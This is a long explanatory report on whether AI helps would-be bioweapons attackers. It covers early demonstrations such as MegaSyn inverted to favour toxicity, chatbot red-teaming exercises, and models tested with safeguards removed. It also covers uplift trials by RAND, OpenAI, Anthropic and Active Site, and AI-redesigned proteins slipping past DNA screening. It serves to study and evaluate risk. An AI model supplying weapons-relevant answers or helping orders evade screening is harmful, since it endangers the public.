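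In *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026), Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta checked these charges against the documents. She found no assessment that US-funded research had caused the pandemic, and no NIH-funded virus that could have become the pandemic virus. Fauci had recommended scientists the agencies might consult. The Washington Examiner's *Timeline of Fauci's involvement in the origin of COVID-19 debate* presents the records as proof that the agencies relied heavily on him. But in one email chain, officials considered him as an outside reviewer and rejected him because he would appear to have a conflict of interest. DiResta considers both a laboratory incident and natural spillover possible.

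Fauci's critics have a better argument about what he told Congress in 2021, when he denied that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. He was using the narrow definition in the 2017 rules. In 2024 NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told a House committee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research there in the general sense of the term. Fauci's answer was defensible under the rules but misleading to most listeners. Whichever definition is used, the funding does not show that the work caused the pandemic.

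On 29 July, the day after the government announced its new research policy, Fauci appeared before the Senate homeland security committee. Its Republican chairman, Rand Paul, had subpoenaed him and published more than a thousand pages of Fauci's pandemic diary. Fauci invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself more than 100 times, even when senators asked him what day it was. Republicans argued that he had nothing to fear because Biden had pardoned him for everything he did between 2014 and January 2025. Democrats called the hearing political, and Fauci said Paul had repeatedly promised to jail him. Legal experts in *Why was Fauci held in contempt for pleading the 5th* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) note that the pardon would not cover false statements at the hearing or prosecution by a state.

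On 6 August the committee voted 8 to 5 to hold Fauci in contempt, according to Scientific American, and Paul said he would send the case to the Justice Department without a full Senate vote. The hearing produced no new testimony about the origin of the virus.

Critics are largely right that experts closed the question too early in 2020. The administration then made the same mistake in the other direction, with less excuse, since its own agencies had told it in January 2025 that both explanations were plausible. In testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, a member of a group that reviewed records for Gabbard alleged that intelligence officials had spent years covering up the truth about the pandemic. Secrecy makes the problem worse because outsiders cannot check such a charge while large parts of the records remain blacked out. In *Former CIA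 officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reported that a retired CIA officer had in November 2026 disputed the claim by the intelligence director's office that it could release no more. The officer said that the reports were still readable after officials had removed the sensitive parts.

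## The first AI bioweapon demonstrations, 2022 to 2024

Officials began to worry about purely computational work in 2022, when a small drug company showed that its software could design poisons, though the federal research ban of 2026 leaves most such work alone. By the end of 2023 the vice-president of the United States was warning of bioweapons formulated by artificial intelligence (AI), and bioterrorism had become a standard public example of the harm AI could do. Much of the public case for concern rested on four events in which nobody made a weapon: a paper about toxic molecules, a classroom exercise, a box of test tubes and a Senate hearing.

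### Forty thousand molecules

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals of Raleigh, North Carolina, to speak at a 2021 conference about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict their effects on the body. It normally lowers the scores of molecules predicted to be toxic. For the talk, chief executive Sean Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina made it reward predicted toxicity instead, and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

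Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Ekins and Urbina left the program running overnight on a 2015 Mac. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included VX, whose structure nobody had entered, and other known chemical weapons. The models predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. Uneasy about what they had done, the two researchers did not narrow down the list or make any of the substances. They published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

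The figure of 40,000 counts the molecules that passed a threshold the researchers had chosen, so a stricter threshold would have given a smaller number. Nobody tested whether any of the new molecules were poisonous, stable or possible to make. A shortage of designs had not been holding attackers back either, as the conference organisers pointed out in September 2022. Their paper, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), called the result a wake-up call but added that chemists already know how to make the traditional nerve agents, which would be easier than working out how to make a new one. Invernizzi was an author of both this paper and the one that reported the 40,000 molecules. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) mocked the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons "as if we didn't already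 have enough of them". A new agent might still appeal to an attacker because inspectors work partly from lists of known chemicals, but that advantage would matter more to a state than to a beginner.

All the molecules were chemicals, which cannot multiply or spread from one victim to the next as a virus can. The difference also matters in practice, since Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin while its biological programme failed. But the press soon blurred the distinction, with some help from the researchers. The paper used the term "biochemical weapons", as did King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Tech Brew (2022) told readers that such algorithms "can easily be inverted to develop bioweapons". Scientific American referred to chemical weapons in its headline but asked in the article whether the work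 could lead to "an actual biological weapon". The Verge opened with the six hours and the 40,000 "potentially lethal molecules", in a passage that Ingram quotes.

The White House took an interest at once. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the slides for a later talk, Ekins lists a contact with its science office and the National Security Council in March 2022, the month the paper was published. A Pentagon agency and several arms-control bodies then sent invitations, and the FBI telephoned. Lentzos hoped the paper would be a starting point for policy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology would readily help to make a weapon. Ekins had doubts of his own, asking "should it have even happened?" on a slide that also said publishing got more people to engage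 with the problem.

### The MIT classroom exercise

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought a different kind of AI to public attention. Such chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Anybody can use a chatbot, whereas a drug-design program is useful mainly to chemists.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had warned for years that advances in biology would let many more people start a pandemic. In 2023 his class tested whether chatbots could help a non-expert do so. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) reports that students without scientific training worked with instructors in three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer, several chatbots and an hour.

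The chatbots named four viruses that experts already considered pandemic threats, explained in outline how scientists produce them, and pointed to published methods and commercial services. They gave most of these answers without refusing. The students did no laboratory work and did not have time to go through a procedure with a chatbot. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that once scientists have credibly identified pandemic viruses, chatbots will put them within reach of many people, even those with little or no laboratory experience.

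Soice and colleagues write that chatbots "cannot yet" walk non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one if someone deliberately released it. They attribute this more to gaps in public knowledge about which viruses would work than to any weakness of the chatbots. The chatbots had also overlooked a serious technical obstacle to making one of the four. In the methods section, they describe the work as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records. Participants had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and could use search engines on their own devices during the hour.

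*Science* covered the exercise under the headline "Could chatbots help devise the next pandemic virus?" The chatbots had named four viruses from published research, and nobody had asked them to devise one. The paper's recommendations followed the students' findings more closely than the headline did. It called for outside experts to test large models before release, developers to leave the most dangerous papers out of the training data, and every DNA supplier to carry out *synthesis screening*, which means checking what customers order and who they are.

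### The box of test tubes

In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box into a White House meeting. It held about a dozen test tubes containing pieces of synthetic DNA that a skilled scientist might have used to build a dangerous pathogen. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing the chatbot Claude for its maker, Anthropic.

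The public heard about the box more than a year later. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with Casagrande entering the White House grounds and says that a chatbot "had given him the deadly recipe". The pseudonymous chemist Chemjobber quotes more of the article in a scornful blog post, *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024). In April 2026, The New York Times published a second account, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, which differs from Bloomberg Law's on several basic facts.

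| | Bloomberg, 2024 | The New York Times, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Claude | ChatGPT |
| Its part | Suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials | Gave accurate instructions for assembling a pathogen and said which materials to buy |
| Who obtained the DNA | Esvelt, at Casagrande's request | Not stated |
| Who packed the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who took it to the White House | Casagrande | An unnamed colleague of Esvelt's |
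| Contents | Not infectious without technical laboratory work | Unassembled |

Both men may have consulted chatbots, which would explain part of the conflict between the accounts, but it is harder to explain how each could have packed the box. The choice of chatbot matters for judging motives. In Bloomberg's version, Anthropic paid for the research and let its contractor brief the government on the dangers of its own product. In the *Times* version, an academic questioned another company's chatbot, and Anthropic was not involved.

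The box showed that in 2023 an established geneticist at a famous university could buy worrying pieces of DNA. This weakness in synthesis screening would exist without chatbots. The demonstration also suggested that a chatbot could give useful answers to an expert who knew what to ask and could recognise a mistake. Esvelt and Casagrande, two of the world's better-qualified people for this work, had completed an early step. The demonstration provided no evidence that a beginner could have done the same, that the chatbot gave them information they did not already have, or that either of them could have turned the box's contents into a working virus without further skilled work.

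Chemjobber wrote that Casagrande "may as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant". The comparison goes too far, because a steak does not contain the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen, and governments have reason to care who can order that material. But Chemjobber also complained that a university library would probably be more useful to an attacker than a chatbot, and the box could not show whether that was true.

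*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum in December 2023, describes how his team tested AI models with several dozen questions about every stage of making and using a biological weapon. The team asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. The team also asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote that his team would probably have judged the risk to be low a year earlier, and that models that could truly help an attacker might already exist in another year.

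### Dario Amodei's testimony

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks", as Fox News reported. A six-month study with biosecurity experts had found that current AI tools could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

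Press accounts dropped some of the qualifications in Amodei's forecast. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave the shorter end of his range, "as little as two years". The Washington Times (2023) turned the substantial risk he had described into a warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) also mentioned human extinction, which he had treated as a separate, longer-term danger. The line beneath it wrongly called him a senator, but correctly reported that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon.

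Amodei accepted that ordinary sources lack essential knowledge, in contrast to the usual claim that the internet makes weapons easy to build. The dispute is about whether a chatbot can supply that knowledge. A model trained on text might connect facts scattered across thousands of papers, or suggest why an experiment had failed. One of Casagrande's colleagues, who had done postdoctoral work on a pandemic-capable virus, found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with it at about a postdoctoral level. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) that AI might replace some experts' work in future but could not reproduce the tacit knowledge people gain in a laboratory.

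Outsiders had little chance to check who was right about the models of 2023. Anthropic had published a short account of more than 150 hours of testing, but declined to tell Semafor more about the findings. It had a reasonable excuse, since detailed results could be an information hazard. It also had mixed commercial interests in the debate. A warning of this kind advertises a product's capabilities and can justify rules that burden competitors, but it also invites regulation of the company that gives it.

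### The executive order and the dispute over open models

Four days before Amodei testified, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised President Biden that they would test their models for biological and other risks before release. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI with several biological provisions.

- Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.
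- The definition of the models that concerned the government included those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use biological weapons.
- The White House science office had to write a framework for synthesis screening, and researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it.
- Officials had to study how AI might increase biological risks and how it might help to reduce them.

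Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Most reports of the speech left out her next point, that AI was already harming people in less spectacular ways and that these harms also deserved attention. One of her examples was an elderly patient who lost his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. The same day, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that named biotechnology as an area of particular concern.

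It is plausible that the demonstrations influenced the order, but hard to prove. Officials had met Ekins's team and seen Casagrande's box, and the screening requirement addressed the weakness that the box exposed. But specialists had called for screening since 2006, and the health department had issued voluntary guidance in 2010. As with Clinton's stockpile, a vivid account seems to have helped a proposal that already had supporters. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and found plenty more to worry about. The film has no pathogen in it, so it cannot explain the order's biological provisions.

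Some specialists thought the order might not go far enough. In November, Inglesby, who co-wrote Dark Winter, asked Congress to commission a rapid assessment of whether the order would adequately cover the most serious biological risks.

The risk of biological weapons also became a leading argument against openly released models. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately, so its developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw it, and users can remove its safety training. In October 2023 Esvelt and colleagues published a second exercise, in which 17 people questioned an open model from Meta with and without its safeguards. The version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information they wanted. Supporters of open models answered that openness helped researchers, small companies and people who test for flaws, and that a ban needed better evidence than this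 exercise.

Semafor compared the argument with one from 1995, when the Oklahoma City bombing led Senator Dianne Feinstein to propose banning bomb recipes from the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrow law that seems to have had little effect. Homemade bombs had killed hundreds of people by then, but nobody had used a chatbot to make a biological weapon when Semafor made the comparison.

Biden's order had also asked the Commerce Department to study open models. In July 2024 the department recommended that the government monitor them, but found too little evidence to justify restricting them. That September, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic uses of AI. Biological weapons were among the bill's main examples of such uses.

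President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The screening framework, which officials had published in April 2024, remained in place for a few more months. Trump's gain-of-function order of May 2025 then required officials to revise or replace it.

### The missing comparison with internet search

In November 2023 a blogger writing as 1a3orn published "Propaganda or Science", an essay about a policy paper that urged caution over open models. 1a3orn checked the paper's citations on bioterrorism and found that they were weaker evidence than the paper implied. Several referred to demonstrations like the MIT exercise, which showed that a chatbot would discuss a dangerous subject but had no comparison group using only the internet.

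Such a comparison measures *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Suppose eight out of ten volunteers find a piece of information with a chatbot. If seven out of ten can find it with a search engine, the chatbot has helped one person in ten, but if only one can, it has helped seven. A study that tests only the chatbot would find eight out of ten in both cases.

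In June 2023 the Oxford researcher Jonas Sandbrink, who was worried about AI, acknowledged in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that it was an open question whether chatbots of the time taught dangerous subjects better than search engines did. He saw reasons to expect that they eventually would, because a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and mention things the user did not know to ask about. Two months later *Vox* ran an essay of his under the headline "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy".

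The criticism applied to Anthropic's testimony as well as to academic papers. Amodei said that some of the knowledge was not on Google, but experts considering an answer hard to find is not the same as volunteers searching for it and failing. Casagrande acknowledged this gap more openly than most, telling the Senate forum that red-teaming alone could not show whether a model was a better source than a search engine "or even a library", and that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison. Anthropic later adopted the same standard, writing that researchers should measure AI's usefulness against the most accessible alternative, the internet.

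### The RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the first well-known comparison of planning a biological attack with and without a chatbot. About a dozen teams of three played terrorists, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet. They had up to seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work for each member. Expert judges then scored how workable their plans were. On 25 January 2024, RAND reported no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores, and none of the plans was good enough to work.

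The press and public had already heard other versions of this study's results. In October 2023, after RAND released a preliminary report, *The Guardian* ran the headline "AI chatbots could help plan bioweapon attacks, report finds". In December Casagrande, whose firm had helped with the trial, told senators that teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side. He warned that the finding was preliminary because of the small number of teams. RAND then erred in the other direction when it announced the final result, claiming in its headline that current AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. A trial with a dozen teams could easily miss a moderate effect, and if every plan is poor, it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would help a group closer to success.

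OpenAI published a larger trial on 31 January. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The biologists had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten.

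Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than biologists without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

With only 25 people in each group, however, a real effect can easily look like chance. Suppose that individual scores typically differed from their group's average by two points. The standard error of the difference between two groups would be

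2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points

The 95% range around the biologists' gain of 0.88 would then run from about −0.2 to 2.0, which includes both no effect and a substantial one. A trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, objected that OpenAI had made statistical significance even harder to reach by correcting for multiple comparisons, and that a simpler analysis would have given a more worrying result. The correction is standard practice and reduces false alarms, but it also makes real effects easier to miss, and in safety research that may be the more serious mistake.

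Both trials measured answers on paper, not whether anybody could carry out the work, so better scores might have overstated the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic also had an interest in the results of such studies, and most of the materials had to stay secret. Even so, the two trials were much better evidence about the chatbots of 2023 than the classroom exercise or the box. The policy world took note of them. In August 2024 the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) wrote that the help available from current tools "remains marginal", though it expected that to change. In "The Reality of AI and Biorisk", published that December, Aidan Peppin and colleagues judged much of the research speculative or weak in method. They found no sign of an immediate risk from existing models and called for better ways to study future ones.

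### Warnings about future models

The people behind the early demonstrations could reply that they had always been concerned with future models. Soice and colleagues had written "cannot yet", Amodei had spoken of two to three years, and the paper on Meta's open model had the word "future" in its title. They could also argue that if companies waited for a trial to find strong uplift, millions of people might already have the model, and nobody could recall an open model. They had a reason to expect trouble soon, because models had improved rapidly in Casagrande's tests.

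This is a good defence of issuing a warning, and it proved right about the pace of progress. By 2025 ChatGPT had outscored 94% of expert virologists on difficult laboratory questions, as The New York Times later reported. It justifies leaving out the comparison group less well, because a forecast of growing uplift needs a starting point. A model can get much better at answering questions without helping an attacker much more than a search engine would, if the hard part is the laboratory work. The demonstrations also reached the public mostly as news about what AI could already do, so a reader who learned that a chatbot had provided a "deadly recipe" would not have taken it as a forecast.

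Trials in 2025 and 2026 tested newer models and, in some cases, real laboratory work, but the press still cited the oldest demonstration. In September 2026, the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review published *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to bioweapons"), with the 40,000 toxic molecules and the six hours in the headline. Those molecules were chemicals, not biological agents, and Ekins's team had never made any of them. The summary beneath the headline repeats the figure as evidence that the danger is real, then adds that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

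## Trials and forecasts of AI's help to would-be attackers, and how they were reported

In 2025 and 2026 researchers ran many of the comparisons that the early demonstrations had lacked, testing people who had a chatbot against people who had only the internet. One team had 153 beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks. The results ranged from a large effect on written answers to no clear effect on finished laboratory work, and readers could seldom tell from the headlines whether a study had measured written answers or laboratory work.

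### From exam questions to a working weapon

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express *uplift*, the gain from AI over ordinary tools such as search engines, as a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people with AI did five times as well. If nobody can do the task without AI but somebody can with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues think such a result deserves the closest scrutiny. They also want researchers to test the AI system alone, to show whether its users add anything or just pass on its answers.

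The ratio doesn't show the initial success rate. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of 5, but in the first case nearly everybody still fails. The ratio's meaning also depends on the task. Researchers use a range of tasks, and those closer to an attack are more expensive to test.

| Rung | What researchers measure | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether an AI system, or a person using one, gives the right answers | Whether a beginner would know what to ask, or could act on the answer |
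| Written plans | How many marks experts give a plan | Whether anybody could carry it out |
| Laboratory work | Whether people complete real procedures with harmless material | Whether they could get materials and equipment in secret and combine all the steps |

Nobody can ethically run a trial of whether AI helps people build a working biological weapon, so every claim about that is an inference from evidence on less advanced tasks.

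### The exam behind the 94% figure

The claim that ChatGPT beat 94% of expert virologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam about laboratory problems and the weakest kind of evidence in this section. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and must identify the most likely cause. Researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, wrote the test with virologists and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and two universities. They looked for questions that a web search would not answer.

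TIME was the first to report the results, in April 2025. According to Chow's article, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own declared areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, states the well-known 94% figure precisely as the share of experts o3 outperformed on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong.

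No one did any laboratory work for the test, despite TIME's headline, and the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model released in November, calls the test a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Scores from different companies are not always comparable, because some developers leave out the questions that require images, which make up 172 of the 279 in the version that the Beam report describes.

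The result was still important because at least some of the know-how that sceptics had counted as a barrier can evidently be put into words. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told Chow that earlier tests had measured models' academic knowledge, whereas this one covered what experienced colleagues pass on in person. AI companies also took notice. xAI cited the work in a memo about safeguards it might add to its chatbot, Grok, and OpenAI told TIME that it had put new biological protections on o3. By December 2026 o3 was several generations old, and much stronger models were available to anyone.

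Measuring uplift requires testing people who use an AI system, not just the system itself. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. ("LLM" stands for large language model, and *in silico* means on a computer.) Novices who could use any of several chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets for which expert scores were available, novices with a chatbot beat experts without one. But the chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the tools.

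### Anthropic's 2.53-fold improvement

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a trial with its new model, Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Anthropic hired groups of eight to ten people through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of key steps. The trial's best-known result is a 2.53-fold improvement. The trial comes first among the biological results in the system card, the long technical document that Anthropic published with the model.

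The 2.53-fold figure compares scores, not chances of success. Suppose a plan needs ten correct steps to work, and people without AI get three right. A 2.53-fold improvement would bring them to between seven and eight, and the plan would still fail. A much smaller improvement, from eight correct steps to ten, would make the plan work. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

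The groups were also so small that one or two unusually good participants could have changed the average substantially. Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's studies among several with too few participants or other design weaknesses. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. They also agree with Gary Marcus's criticism of OpenAI's January 2024 trial and argue that strict statistical corrections can hide real dangers. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked more broadly how much any such test reveals about real weapons.

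Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They make it harder to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and harder to steal the model. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that people with the model did "significantly" better than people with Google or earlier models.

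Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons, whereas the word "triggers" suggests that the model had crossed a threshold. The company called the safeguards precautionary, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it had begun preparing them for future models before it needed them. Anthropic therefore required evidence that the model was safe before it would go without the safeguards, which is a sensible rule when a trial is too small to give a clear answer. It named its own test results as the reason for the safeguards, which is better evidence of influence than exists for *The Cobra Event* or Dark Winter. Anthropic had released several stronger Claude models by December 2026, so the 2.53 figure describes a model that most of its users no longer use.

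### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. Their tasks together modelled how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy.

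The trial randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, and GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The chatbot group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, and two more successes in the chatbot group would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for about 40% of the chatbot group and 19% of the internet group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

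Chatbots did seem to help with parts of the work. In the chatbot group, 69% grew human cells over several generations, against 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The chatbot group as a whole reached that point about six days sooner, and chatbot users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, devised after the trial, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

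Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often cannot tell when an answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up question.

More than half of the internet group in the trial kept their cells alive, a surprise for people who stress laboratory skill. The college students in Georgia's review of *Barriers to Bioweapons* had failed at a similar task. With time and a good video, beginners could carry out some procedures that experts regard as a craft.

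Even a participant who completed every task would have been far from making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Participants also did not have to hide. A real attacker, however, could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and ask other people for help. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board and commented on the design, but had no authority over it.

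### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is an article about the trial. Its title implies that the chatbots didn't help, but a trial of 153 people was too small to establish that, and Hong and colleagues themselves found a "modest performance benefit". The article itself is more useful, and presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the messages between participants and chatbots. The chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, including about which materials to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

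The trial may therefore already be out of date. If bad advice was part of what stopped people in 2025, better models will remove that obstacle, and by December 2026 all three companies had released models well beyond those in the trial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same day as the SecureBio article, describes a test of one of them, GPT-6 Astra, on 100 routine tasks that involved interpreting raw laboratory results. The company reports improvements over its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as well as remaining weaknesses. But neither article shows that more beginners would now finish the work. Accurate advice is a result from the lower rungs, where chatbots had already done well in 2025.

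### What experts and forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

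The fivefold increase is a judgement about a hypothetical world, but it is easy to misquote as a forecast. Part of the assumption looked less hypothetical once o3 had beaten most individual virologists. Righetti similarly calculated that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

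The Active Site trial is a rough check on that assumption. Its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so mid-2025 chatbots probably gave beginners less help than Righetti assumed, at least within eight weeks. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, was estimating what would follow from the larger gain and did not claim that it had happened.

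The Institute also asked 77 people who did not yet know the trial's result to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for the share of beginners who would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 experienced forecasters | 8% | 16% |
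| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, but the groups were small enough that chance could explain the order. After seeing the results, 65 of the respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question covered accidents as well as attacks, so better help for beginners could affect only some of that risk.

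Parry and colleagues then asked respondents to suppose that a later trial found 25% success with chatbots and 5% without. The median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. In the earlier survey, experts had put the risk at 1.5% if AI had a set of abilities that included a high exam score. The panels and questions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many experts had inferred a lot from exam results before anybody had tested beginners in a laboratory. Respondents to the later survey expected only 7% of a chatbot group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues caution that AI has improved faster on exams than most forecasters expected.

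### A gap in DNA screening and its repair

Besides chatbots, AI programs that design biological molecules might help an attacker. Anyone who wants to make such a molecule usually has to order DNA first, and DNA suppliers use software to screen orders. In late 2023 researchers at Microsoft began to test whether this synthesis screening would catch harmful orders that AI had redesigned. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the study, explains that the researchers used open-source design software to create variants of proteins that already worried biosecurity specialists. Some of the variants got past the screening software.

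The team kept the work confidential for two years and helped the makers of the screening software improve it. The paper appeared in *Science* after these improvements, on 2 October 2025, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The trade publication GlobalSpec reported that the improved software caught 97% of the most dangerous designs in a second trial. The researchers never made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

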